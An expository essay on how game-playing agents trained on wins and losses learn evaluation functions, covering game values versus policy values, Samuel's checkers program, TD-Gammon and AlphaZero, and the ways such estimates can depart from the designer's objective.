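# Whether agents trained on wins and losses form their own evaluation functions, and whether these depart from the objective

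## Objective, reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act in ways that increase the numerical feedback it receives. In a board game, the feedback can be just one number per game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. That number does not show which of forty moves decided the game, or whether the position at move twenty was good, but the agent must still choose a move there. To do this, strong game programs have mostly relied on an evaluation function, which scores positions in unfinished games. Programmers used to write these functions by hand, and many agents now learn them from game results.

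This raises two questions. The first is whether an agent that learns only from wins and losses has to form its own evaluation function. The second is whether that function departs from what the designer asked for. The second question has no clear answer until "departs" is defined, because the word can mean at least four things.

### The terms on a small game tree

Suppose a game between White and Black is two moves from its end. White can play A, B or C. Black then has two replies, one correct and one mistaken, and either ends the game. All numbers are from White's point of view.

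| White's move | Result after Black's correct reply | Result after Black's mistake | Game value | How often this Black errs | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | 0 | 40% | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1 | 80% | 0.6 |

The *objective* is what the designer specified, here the result of the game. The *reward* is the number the agent receives from the training process at a given step. In this tree, and in chess set up the same way, it is zero until the last move and then equals the result. The two terms are needed because a designer can reward the wrong thing. Someone who wants wins but rewards captured pieces may get an agent that captures pieces and loses. When the reward is the result itself, this fault cannot arise, so any departure from the objective must have another cause.

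A *policy*, written π, is a player's rule for choosing moves. It may involve chance. For example, after A, this Black errs with probability 0.4. In a two-player game, π stands for the pair of rules, because the average result depends on how both players choose.

Three further quantities are commonly called "value". The *game value*, v∗, is the result of a position if both sides play perfectly. The *policy value*, vπ, is the average result when play continues under a given policy. The *learned estimate*, v̂, is the number that a trained system gives for the position, usually meant to approximate the policy value. The part of a neural network that produces this estimate is the *value network*.

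### Why perfect play allows only three values

To find game values, one starts at the end. A finished game has the value of its result. Every earlier position s takes its value from its successors s′, the positions one move later:

v∗(s) = the largest v∗(s′), if White is to move

v∗(s) = the smallest v∗(s′), if Black is to move

In the tree, Black picks the smaller number in each row, which gives 0 after A, 0 after B and −1 after C. White picks the largest of those, so the starting position is a draw.

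The largest or smallest of a set of numbers is always one of the numbers in the set. Finished games are scored only +1, 0 or −1, so the two rules give every position one of these values, making it exactly a win, a draw or a loss. This holds only if the game is finite, so that there are final positions to work backward from. The game must also have perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position, since otherwise a player cannot choose separately in each position. Finally, it must not involve chance, because dice would add an average to the rule. Chess meets all three conditions, and Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed to the fifty-move drawing rule as the guarantee that a game ends.

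Game theorists usually credit the result to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. The theorem is not in doubt, but the credit is somewhat loose. According to Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Zermelo did not reason backward from the end of the game and was mainly interested in how many moves a forced win can take. They find a clear statement of the three-way claim in a paper by László Kalmár from 1928–29, and what seems to be the first proof by backward reasoning in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, agrees that the three-way claim follows from what Zermelo asserted but judges his arguments for it incomplete.

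People have worked out the values for some games. In Connect Four, the first player wins with perfect play, but only by opening in the centre column. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) uses this result, which dates from 1988, to check its methods. For chess positions with few pieces, the values are recorded in endgame tablebases, which *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes as lists of the outcome with best play, filled in by this backward procedure. For chess as a whole, the theorem establishes only that a value exists. Shannon imagined that two players who knew it would resign or agree a draw before making a move.

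So a score of 0.7 for a chess position cannot be its value under perfect play. It could be a forecast, for instance that between these players the position leads to a win 80% of the time, a draw 10% and a loss 10%. It could also express uncertainty about the exact value, such as a 70% chance that the position is a forced win and a 30% chance that it is a draw. Shannon noticed that perfect play has only three exact values while any practical evaluation has a nearly continuous range, and he thought this was proper. A player who is a queen ahead may have an easy win and a player who is a pawn ahead a very difficult one, although perfect players would treat the two positions alike.

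The restriction to three values holds for chess, Go and Connect Four, but not for games with chance or hidden information. In backgammon, which has dice, the exact value of a position under perfect play can be a fraction. The same is true of games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) discusses a position in Fog of War chess, a variant that hides part of the board, in which one tactic wins immediately with probability at least one half against any opponent.

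### Where the preference for A comes from

The policy value obeys a similar recursion, with an average in place of the maximum and minimum:

vπ(s) = the sum, over the legal moves m, of π(m | s) × vπ(s′)

Here π(m | s) is the probability of playing m in position s, and s′ is the position after m. The equation is a special case of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion of reinforcement learning. The general form adds any reward for the move and a discount for delay. Neither is needed when the reward is zero until the end and a late win counts as much as an early one.

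After A, Black errs 40% of the time, so the policy value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. After B it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Both game values are 0. An agent maximising its average result against this Black should prefer A, but only because Black errs more often after A. The two moves are equally good against a perfect Black, and B is better against a Black who errs more often after B.

An opponent's mistakes can make a losing move score highest, as well as break ties. Move C loses against perfect play, but this Black misses the refutation four times in five, so C has the highest policy value of the three moves, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. An agent trained only against this opponent could learn to play C, and this would be the right choice by the objective as measured in its training games.

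The ranking also depends on how draws are scored. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* reports both expected score, which counts a draw as half a point, and win percentage, which counts a draw as nothing. Expected score is the policy value rescaled as (vπ + 1)/2, so A scores 0.7 and B 0.55. Win percentage is a different objective. If Black erred after C only 60% of the time, C would have a higher win percentage than A, 60 to 40, but a lower average result, 0.2 to 0.4.

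*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a chess case close to A and B. AlphaZero, a program that learned from games against itself, was playing Black in a drawn position and chose a pawn move that forces the draw at once. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", arguing that other moves also draw without risk to Black and give White a chance to go wrong. The paper attributes the choice to AlphaZero's training, which aims at the expected outcome against an equally strong opponent, so that one equalising move is as good as another. In the terms above, the pawn move and the alternatives all have a policy value near 0 when AlphaZero plays both sides, but their policy values differ when a human plays White, as the grandmaster assumed. This is one position and one expert's opinion, so it doesn't show how often the difference matters.

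Knowing the exact value of every position in a game does not determine which drawing move to play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that has all of these values for its game. Its designers added a rule for choosing among draws, which steers the program toward those that look difficult for the opponent. In their tests on the standard version of the game, once play was heading for a certain kind of drawn ending, the opponent almost always made a mistake before reaching it, and the program won. Those wins depended on information about players that the game values do not include.

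A policy value depends on the kind of errors players make as well as how often they make them. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* explains that when Stockfish, a leading chess engine, is set to play more weakly, it evaluates several candidate moves at shallow depth and adds a random bias that can favour a worse one. People do not make mistakes in this way. A policy value from games between weakened engines may therefore not hold for human players of the same nominal strength, and the paper uses its strength settings only to order the engines from weaker to stronger.

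Since a learned estimate aims at the policy value, its distance from the game value has two parts:

v̂ − v∗ = (v̂ − vπ) + (vπ − v∗)

If a network gives 0.55 for the position after A, 0.4 of that correctly reflects how this Black plays and 0.15 is error. The two are easy to confuse in practice. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) compares a network's output with the known values of tic-tac-toe, a solved game. Such a comparison measures the sum of the two.

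### Four methods that use or produce estimates

A *rollout* is a game played from a given position to its end to sample the result. The average result of enough rollouts is a good estimate of the policy value. A hundred rollouts after A would give about forty wins and sixty draws, with a standard error of roughly 0.05 on the average. The estimate applies only to the policy that chose the moves in the rollouts, so if those moves are random, the average describes random play.

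*Bootstrapping* updates estimates without waiting for the final result. The training process moves the estimate for one position a fraction α of the way toward the estimate for a later one: v̂(s) becomes v̂(s) + α[v̂(s′) − v̂(s)]. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0 rises to 0.04 if the later position is rated 0.4. Over many games, information about results spreads from final positions to earlier ones. However, a mistaken estimate for a later position also spreads to the earlier one.

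*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows a tree of likely continuations and averages what it finds below each move. In the form that Grupen and colleagues set out, the program keeps for every move a visit count N, a total value W, the average Q = W/N, and a prior probability P from a policy network. Each simulation runs down the tree by choosing the move with the largest Q + U, where

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves in the position) / (1 + N)

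The constant c controls exploration. U is large for moves that have a high probability under the policy network and few visits. When the program reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree, gets a value estimate from the network (older programs used a rollout), and adds that estimate to W for every move on the path, with the sign set so that positive values favor the side making that move. After a fixed number of simulations, it chooses a move according to the visit counts. Q is an average, so it can differ from the game value. If 40% of the simulations after A pass through Black's mistake, Q is 0.4. As the search sends more of them through the correct reply, Q falls toward 0.

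In *actor-critic* training, the agent learns a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic, which is used to train the actor. Suppose White chooses A and B equally often, so that the policy value before the move is 0.25, and the critic estimates this correctly. A win is then 0.75 better than expected and a draw 0.25 worse. Training makes a move more likely when the result is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. Results average 0.15 above the critic's estimate for A and 0.15 below it for B, so the policy shifts toward A. This raises the policy value, so the critic has to keep updating its estimate for as long as the actor is learning.

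### Four ways to differ from the objective

An evaluation can differ from the objective in kind. A value estimate predicts future reward, so it is a different function from the reward itself even when the prediction is perfect. When an agent can force mate in four moves, for example, the reward for the current move is 0 but a correct value estimate is +1. Designers would not want to remove this difference, because it is the reason for having an estimate.

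*Policy dependence* is the gap between the policy value and the game value. For example, a program rates one drawn ending above another because its opponents tend to lose that one. This is usually harmless and often useful, but it becomes a problem when the opponents change. Move C does well against the Black in the table but loses every game against a perfect Black.

*Estimation error* is the gap between the learned estimate and the quantity it is meant to approximate. For example, a network might give +0.6 to a blocked position in which one side has an extra bishop but no way through, even though such positions ended in draws in its training games. The network is still estimating the right quantity, but errors like this lose points, and a designer would want to find and reduce them.

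*Goal divergence*, the kind that would trouble a designer most, occurs when an agent keeps seeking a *proxy* for the objective where the proxy no longer leads to it. A proxy is something that goes along with winning during training, such as material in chess (the pieces a side has on the board). A chess program would show goal divergence if it kept taking queens when its search had already found mate. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. A single bad capture is weak evidence of goal divergence, since a program that merely overrates the resulting position would make the same move. But a program with an estimation error should change its move when search reveals the loss, whereas one that seeks material for its own sake would take the queen anyway, and would only get better at capturing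 queens as its skill increased.

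## The argument that large games require estimates of intermediate positions

Working backward from finished games would give every chess position its exact value, but nobody can carry out that procedure for the whole game, and a player has to move anyway. The usual case for evaluation functions starts from this difficulty. It has four premises:

1. The game tree is too large to search to the end.
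2. The only signal about success comes at the end of the game.
3. The agent must still rank moves that do not end the game.
4. A good ranking requires a score for intermediate positions.

If all four hold, any agent that plays a large game well has such a score, whether a programmer wrote it or the agent learned it.

Teaching texts still give a shorter form of the argument. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, observes that a search generally has to stop after some number of moves, and that the program must then evaluate an unfinished position. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, gives the same reason for having an evaluation function. Both are writing about programs that search, and the argument is stronger for those programs than for agents in general.

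### Premise 1: the size of the tree

Shannon estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives 30 × 30 = 900, or about 10³, possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side before someone resigns, which gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This understates the time, which works out to about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

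The 10¹²⁰ figure also exaggerates the work because many lines pass through the same positions, and the backward procedure values each position only once. Shannon put the number of positions at about 10⁴³. His formula, 64!/(32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶), counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares when pieces of the same type and colour are interchangeable. A machine that handled 10¹⁸ positions a second would still need 10²⁵ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. The premise therefore holds for chess by a wide margin, whichever figure is used.

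A large number of possible paths does not always prevent a game from being solved, though. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that following every path through a checkers game would take 10²¹ centuries on a very fast machine. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play from the starting position, which required covering only part of the game tree.

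A game with an enormous tree can also have a short formula that gives the exact value of every position. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. The winner can be found by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column contains a single one, so the player to move can win, for instance by taking two matches from the pile of 3. This works for piles of any size, without search or estimates. The argument therefore needs to add to premise 1 that no quick formula gives the exact values. Shannon thought that chess would probably never have one, because its rules are arbitrary and complicated.

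Complexity theory partly supports him. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same of Go in 1983 under one common version of its rules. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve in exponential time. Any method that correctly decides who wins from every position on every size of board must have a worst-case running time that grows faster than any fixed power of n. This rules out a formula for generalized chess as quick as the one for Nim.

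These results do not apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, because they describe how running time grows with the size of the board. A single board size has a fixed number of positions, so a complete table of their values would give any answer in one step, however long it took to compile. The results also concern worst cases, and the positions that make the problem hard need not resemble those that occur in play. For ordinary chess, the evidence for premise 1 is Shannon's count and the fact that nobody has found a formula.

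### Premise 2: the late signal

Premise 2 holds by design for the agents discussed here, whose reward is zero until the game ends. The learner therefore has to divide the credit or blame for a win or loss among a very large number of decisions. Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem in his 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*.

It is hard to learn from the result alone which moves to play, because the result carries much less information than the choice of moves. A win, draw or loss carries at most log₂3, or about 1.6, bits, while choosing among 30 moves forty times involves about 200 bits.

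Playing more games helps, but slowly. If one move in a position wins 52% of games and another wins 50%, it takes about 5,000 games with each move before the difference is twice its standard error. In chess this method fails soon after the opening, because most middlegame positions never occur a second time. The learner must apply what it found in one position to others that resemble it. One way to do this is with a scoring function built from general features, such as material or mobility.

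The signal is less remote near the end of a game. An agent that can look three moves ahead will find a mate in three by applying the rules, without estimating any positions. The argument applies to the many positions from which no search reaches a result.

### Premise 3, and a formula for ranking moves

An agent can always move without ranking anything. Shannon mentions two such strategies, playing the first legal move on a list and playing one at random, and calls both extremely poor. So premise 3 applies only to agents that are to play well. For those, he offered a formula:

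f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for king, queen, rook, bishop, knight and pawn. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses, and M stands for the legal moves a side has. The king's weight of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so no other gain can make up for losing the king. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. The dots stand for terms he left out.

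After White's first move, all the pieces are still on the board and no pawn is weak, so every term in the score except mobility is zero. Black has 20 legal moves.

| White's first move | White's legal moves afterwards | f |
|---|---|---|
| e4 | 30 | +1.0 |
| e3 | 30 | +1.0 |
| d4 | 28 | +0.8 |
| Nf3 | 22 | +0.2 |
| a3 | 19 | −0.1 |

The ranking is sensible for such a crude formula. It puts the two most popular opening moves, e4 and d4, near the top and the timid a3 at the bottom, although it gives e4 the same score as the more passive e3. The sizes of the scores are much less believable. A score of +1.0 means that playing e4 is worth an extra pawn, which no chess player would accept.

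The formula also fails in the middle of an exchange. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, it puts White nine points ahead. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow such sequences to a quiet position before applying the formula. Klein gives an example in which material is equal and White seems to have only a slight advantage, but searching a few moves ahead reveals a bishop sacrifice that leads to checkmate or wins material.

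### Premise 4: an order of moves or a numerical value

The conclusion depends most on premise 4, which is too strong as stated. To choose a move, an agent needs to rank the moves available in the position. It does not need to measure how much better one move is than another, or compare the position with positions from other games.

Shannon's own paper contains a counterexample, an imagined "dictionary" listing the correct move for each of the 10⁴³ positions. A machine using it would play perfectly without any scores. Nobody could build the dictionary, but a neural network that turns positions directly into moves could approximate it in compressed form, and agents trained without a value estimate seem to work this way.

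A defender of the premise could answer that any ranking of moves can be written as numbers, with 30 for the best move, 29 for the next and so on. This keeps the premise literally true, but the numbers are not an evaluation function in the usual sense of a single scale for comparing all positions. They do not forecast the result, and the best move in a lost position gets the same 30 as the best move in a won one.

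Search makes the premise more plausible. A program that looks several moves ahead has to compare positions from different branches, so ranking the moves within each position is no longer enough. If the program takes maximums and minimums, it only needs a ranking of all these positions. Doubling or cubing every score wouldn't change its choice of move, because the scores would stay in the same order.

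When a program averages scores, rescaling them can change its choice of move even if their order stays the same. Suppose one move leads to a position scored 0.5, while another leads with equal chance to a position scored 0.9 or one scored 0. The averages are 0.5 and 0.45, so the first move is better. Cubing the scores preserves their order but changes the averages to 0.125 and about 0.36, so the second move now scores higher. Monte Carlo tree search averages its results, and so does any program for a game with dice.

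| How the agent chooses | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Directly, without search | An order among the moves in each position |
| By search with maximums and minimums | An order among positions from different branches |
| By search with averages, or in games with chance | Numbers whose differences are meaningful |

In early work, Samuel compared scoring functions using only the order in which they ranked moves. He took games from checkers books and counted, at each turn, how many legal moves his program rated below the book move (L) and how many it rated above it (H). He then calculated C = (L − H)/(L + H). If the book move ranks third among ten legal moves, L is 7, H is 2 and C is about 0.56. The functions he tried this way scored between 0.2 and about 0.6.

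The four premises imply that a strong player of a large game must rank its moves well. They do not establish that it contains a numerical forecast of the game's result, unless it chooses moves by a method that needs one.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's checkers program was an early attempt to learn a scoring function instead of writing it by hand. According to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952, finished the first version that learned in 1955 and showed it on television in 1956.

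In checkers, a player who cannot move loses, usually because no pieces are left. Ordinary pieces, called men, move only forward, and a man that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, searched further when captures were pending, and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, including control of the center, mobility and threats, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He computed piece advantage separately, counting three points for a king and two for a man, and did not let the program change this term.

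For learning, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, as follows:

1. Alpha scored the current position and saved the score.
2. At its next turn, it searched ahead from the new position and carried the resulting score back.
3. It subtracted the saved score from the new one. Samuel called the difference delta.
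4. If delta was positive, the earlier score had presumably been too low, so features that had raised that score gained weight and features that had lowered it lost weight. If delta was negative, the changes went the other way.

For example, suppose Alpha scores a position at +10, with mobility contributing +8 and an exposed piece −3. One turn later the search returns +16, so delta is +6, which suggests that mobility should count for more and exposure for less. To keep any single move from changing the weights too much, the program set them from a running average, for each feature, of how well the sign of its contribution matched the sign of delta.

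This is bootstrapping, since the program trained each score on a later score. Samuel described the aim as making the score of the present position resemble the score at the end of the most likely line of play. The program never used the final result as the target. It used results more coarsely, having Beta copy Alpha's weights after a game that Alpha won or was leading. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero and continued learning. University of Texas at Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program* gives a different account, which Samuel's paper does not support, in which winning or losing rewarded or punished the weights directly.

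The method worked, though erratically. In the first 28 games of self-play, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at one time or another. Samuel found that bad play by the opponent often misled the program. An opponent's blunder made delta positive, and the program then credited whatever features the earlier position had. Policy dependence was therefore a practical problem. Samuel then made smaller changes when delta was positive. With this and other modifications, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, and the weights became much steadier. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha during part of the second.

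Accounts of how well the program played vary. The University of Texas page puts it at championship level, and the encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* mentions one win against a leading American player. Samuel's own reports are more modest. The 1959 paper says the program had been described as a better-than-average player, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that a much improved version still could not outplay masters. In an epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that learning of this kind had soon approached a plateau. The program had to credit or debit all its features more or less indiscriminately, which left Minsky's problem unsolved, and he attributed its improvement more to speed than to any merit in the procedure.

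### What the piece-advantage term was for

Training scores on later scores has a flaw, which Samuel pointed out in a footnote. The program might keep only features that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so every position would get the same score and delta would always be zero. The scoring function would be perfect by the program's own test but useless for choosing a move.

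The recursion for game values shows why this can happen. If every position has the same score, the recursion holds wherever the game continues, because the largest and smallest of several equal scores are the same. The recursion has a single solution only because finished games have fixed values of +1, 0 and −1. Without those values, scores can be perfectly consistent with one another and have no connection to winning.

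Samuel's fixed piece-advantage term was meant to supply the connection. The program could not remove this term, so a capture changed the score, and other features could gain weight by predicting that change. Samuel regarded the term's sign as part of the definition of the program's task. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at that.

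The protection was incomplete because, as Sutton and Barto point out in their textbook, the adjustable weights can cancel the fixed one. Suppose piece advantage has a fixed weight of 10, and each extra piece adds two moves of mobility on average. A weight of −5 on mobility would then remove most of the effect of a capture, and the score would again be nearly constant. Resetting Alpha's largest weight to zero helped, and Samuel thought this was because it freed the program from a local peak, a set of weights that no small change would improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead have freed the program from a scoring function that was consistent but had little to do with winning.

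Even when the term worked as intended, it tied the score to material, which is a proxy for winning. A feature gained weight if it predicted that the program would soon be ahead in pieces. Material is a good enough proxy in most checkers positions, and Samuel reported that the program played a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was ahead. But after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a particular corner. Piece advantage gives no guidance there, because it stays the same until the last capture. The failure is consistent with the program having learned to forecast material, although Samuel's own explanation was that this type of learning does poorly when the consequences of a move are long delayed or the technique is specialised.

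An earlier version of the program, which stored positions with their scores, had trouble with the same kind of ending for a different reason. In time it could have stored nearly every position with two kings against one as a win. Samuel saw that it would then have no basis for choosing moves that made progress, since every move led to another winning position. He reduced the score slightly for each move of distance, so that nearer wins scored higher. The adjusted score is no longer the game value, but a program that uses it will finish the game.

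Training the last estimates in each game toward the game's actual result gives the estimates a link to real outcomes that they would otherwise lack. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned this way.

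## How agents learn such estimates from results alone

Samuel's checkers program could settle on scores that were consistent with one another but did not predict who would win, because Samuel did not train them on the results of games. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, kept the method of training each estimate on the next one, but trained the last estimate on the game's result. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) trains every estimate directly on the result.

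### TD-Gammon's update

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board. A player can hit a lone enemy checker, called a blot, and send it back to the start. The winner scores one point, or two for a gammon, which is a win before the loser has taken any checkers off the board. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, or roughly 400 continuations. No program can search many turns ahead with that many continuations, so TD-Gammon depended heavily on its evaluation function.

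This function was a neural network. It took the position of the checkers as input, and its four outputs estimated the chances of a normal win or a gammon for White and for Black. During training, the network played both sides. On each turn, it scored the position that each legal move would produce, and the program played the move with the best expected result for that side.

After each move, the training process adjusted every weight w in the network:

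change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate for the position at time t, and α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. ∇Yₖ measures how strongly a small change in w affects the estimate for position k, and the sum runs over all positions up to time t. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

For example, take one output, White's chance of winning, and one weight. Suppose the network outputs 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 for the first three positions of a game, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, and ∇Y is 0.25 for the first position and 0.24 for the second.

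1. The estimate has risen by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so the earlier estimates were presumably too low.
2. The sum is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.365. The first position counts half because it is one step further back.
3. The weight rises by 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.365 = 0.0073.
4. The estimate for the second position rises by about 0.24 × 0.0073, or 0.002.

At the end of the game, the actual result z replaces the next estimate. If the network rated the last position 0.9 for White and White lost, the difference is −0.9. A network that gave every position the same score would have no error in the middle of a game but a large one at the end.

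When λ is 1, the differences between successive estimates from any position onward add up to the final result minus the estimate for that position. For the first position, (Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₃ − Y₂) + … + (z − Y_f) = z − Y₁. If the weights change little during a game, this amounts to training every estimate on the result. When λ is 0, each estimate moves only toward the next one.

The results come from games the network played against itself, so they reflect the policy value of its own play. Tesauro described the target as the expected outcome under perfect play by both sides, which is accurate only to the extent that the network plays well.

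### What TD-Gammon learned

Training began with random weights, so the network's first moves were random and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit, avoid blots and build points, which are positions held by two or more checkers. Tesauro noticed that a simple weighted sum of the inputs could express all of these early strategies. Such a sum gives the same credit for holding a player's 7 point whatever else is on the board. Later the network learned that this point is valuable early in the game but becomes a liability once the player has brought the other checkers home.

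A network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw board position, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which he had trained on expert games and given hand-designed features. The stronger versions of TD-Gammon also received those features as inputs, so strictly speaking they did not learn from results alone. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

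TD-Gammon's evaluations sometimes contradicted expert opinion. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a checker to a point where it risked being hit. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and rollouts in which it played both sides supported this. Some leading players then tried the new move and did well with it in tournaments, and within a few years almost everyone had switched.

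### Why inaccurate estimates can still rank moves

TD-Gammon's estimates of expected points were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. Choosing moves at master level often requires finer distinctions than that, yet the program chose well. Tesauro's explanation is that the candidate moves all change the same position only slightly, so the network treats the resulting positions alike and its errors on them are nearly equal.

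Suppose two moves are really worth 0.20 and 0.17 points, and the network estimates them at 0.32 and 0.28. The errors are 0.12 and 0.11, much larger than the true difference of 0.03, but the network still ranks the better move higher. More generally, if each error has standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation r, the error in their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − r)). With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.14 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.02 when r is 0.98.

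The cancellation should be weaker when the moves lead to very different positions, such as when only one hits a blot. It does not help when the size of the estimate matters. A backgammon player deciding whether to offer or accept a doubling of the stakes needs to know how large the advantage is. TD-Gammon made these decisions by putting its estimates into a standard formula. Robertie thought that minor errors in doubling were one of the program's few weaknesses, which fits this account, although Tesauro did not make the connection.

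Tesauro also credited the dice, which kept sending the program into new positions. Without dice, a program that learns from self-play might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy whose estimates are consistent within that range. He expected games like chess to need some other source of randomness. AlphaZero gets it by adding noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and by choosing moves partly at random during training.

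### AlphaZero's network and its training

AlphaZero uses one neural network with two outputs, or heads. For a position s, the policy head gives a probability for every legal move, written p, and the value head gives a single number v between −1 and +1. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define v as an estimate of the expected result from s. Training repeats four steps:

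1. The program plays games against itself, running 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search before each move.
2. For each position, it records π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and later z, the result of the game for the side to move.
3. It adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on a sample of recorded positions.
4. It plays further games with the updated network.

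The loss is:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head on results. If v was 0.4, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if the player won and 0.16 if the game was drawn. The second term trains the policy head to predict how the search distributes its visits among moves. If the search made all its visits to one move, the term is 0.69 if the policy head gave that move a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The last term penalizes large weights, which reduces overfitting.

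The search averages v over the positions where its simulations stop, using the actual result instead if the game has ended there. It usually finds better moves than the policy head alone. Training the policy head on π therefore improves the next search, and the value head then trains on the results of stronger play.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. It lost no games in a 100-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

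### Why v aims at the policy value

Suppose the same position occurs in many training games with average result z̄. For any estimate v, the average of the first term in the loss is:

average of (z − v)² = (z̄ − v)² + the variance of z

The variance does not depend on v, so the loss is smallest when v equals the average z̄, which is the policy value for the players that produced the games.

In the small game tree at the start, the position after move A is a draw with perfect play, but Black errs 40% of the time and loses. If the network gives the exact game value, 0, its average squared error is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40. If it gives the policy value, 0.4, the error is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Move C loses against perfect play but wins 80% of the time against this Black, so the error is 3.2 for the exact value of −1 and 0.64 for the policy value of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the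 estimate away from the game value whenever players make mistakes.

In self-play, Black is also learning. Once the search finds the refutation of move C, C begins to lose and its estimate falls. If both sides eventually played perfectly, the policy value would equal the game value, but the loss function does not guarantee that they will.

The value estimate v predicts the results of games between weaker players than the AlphaZero that plays matches. In the self-play games used for training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move with deliberate noise, and the recorded games come from several recent versions of the network. In the match against Stockfish, it had a minute per move, enough to examine nearly five million positions.

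*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes training runs in which, to save time, the program could resign 80% of its games when its expected score fell to 5% or less. The recorded result of a resigned game therefore depends partly on the network's own judgment. The other 20% of games continued to the end, which would reveal whether the network was resigning too early.

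Tesauro expected deterministic games to be harder than backgammon for this kind of learning, partly because their values under perfect play jump between win, draw and loss. AlphaZero does not have to learn those jumps because its target is an average over imperfect games, and that average can change gradually between positions, even in chess.

### Errors that averaging removes

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search tolerates errors in v because it averages many estimates, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. A search that takes maximums and minimums tends to carry the largest errors back to the current move. If the estimates for 100 equally good positions have independent errors with standard deviation 0.1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the largest estimate will typically be too high by about 0.25.

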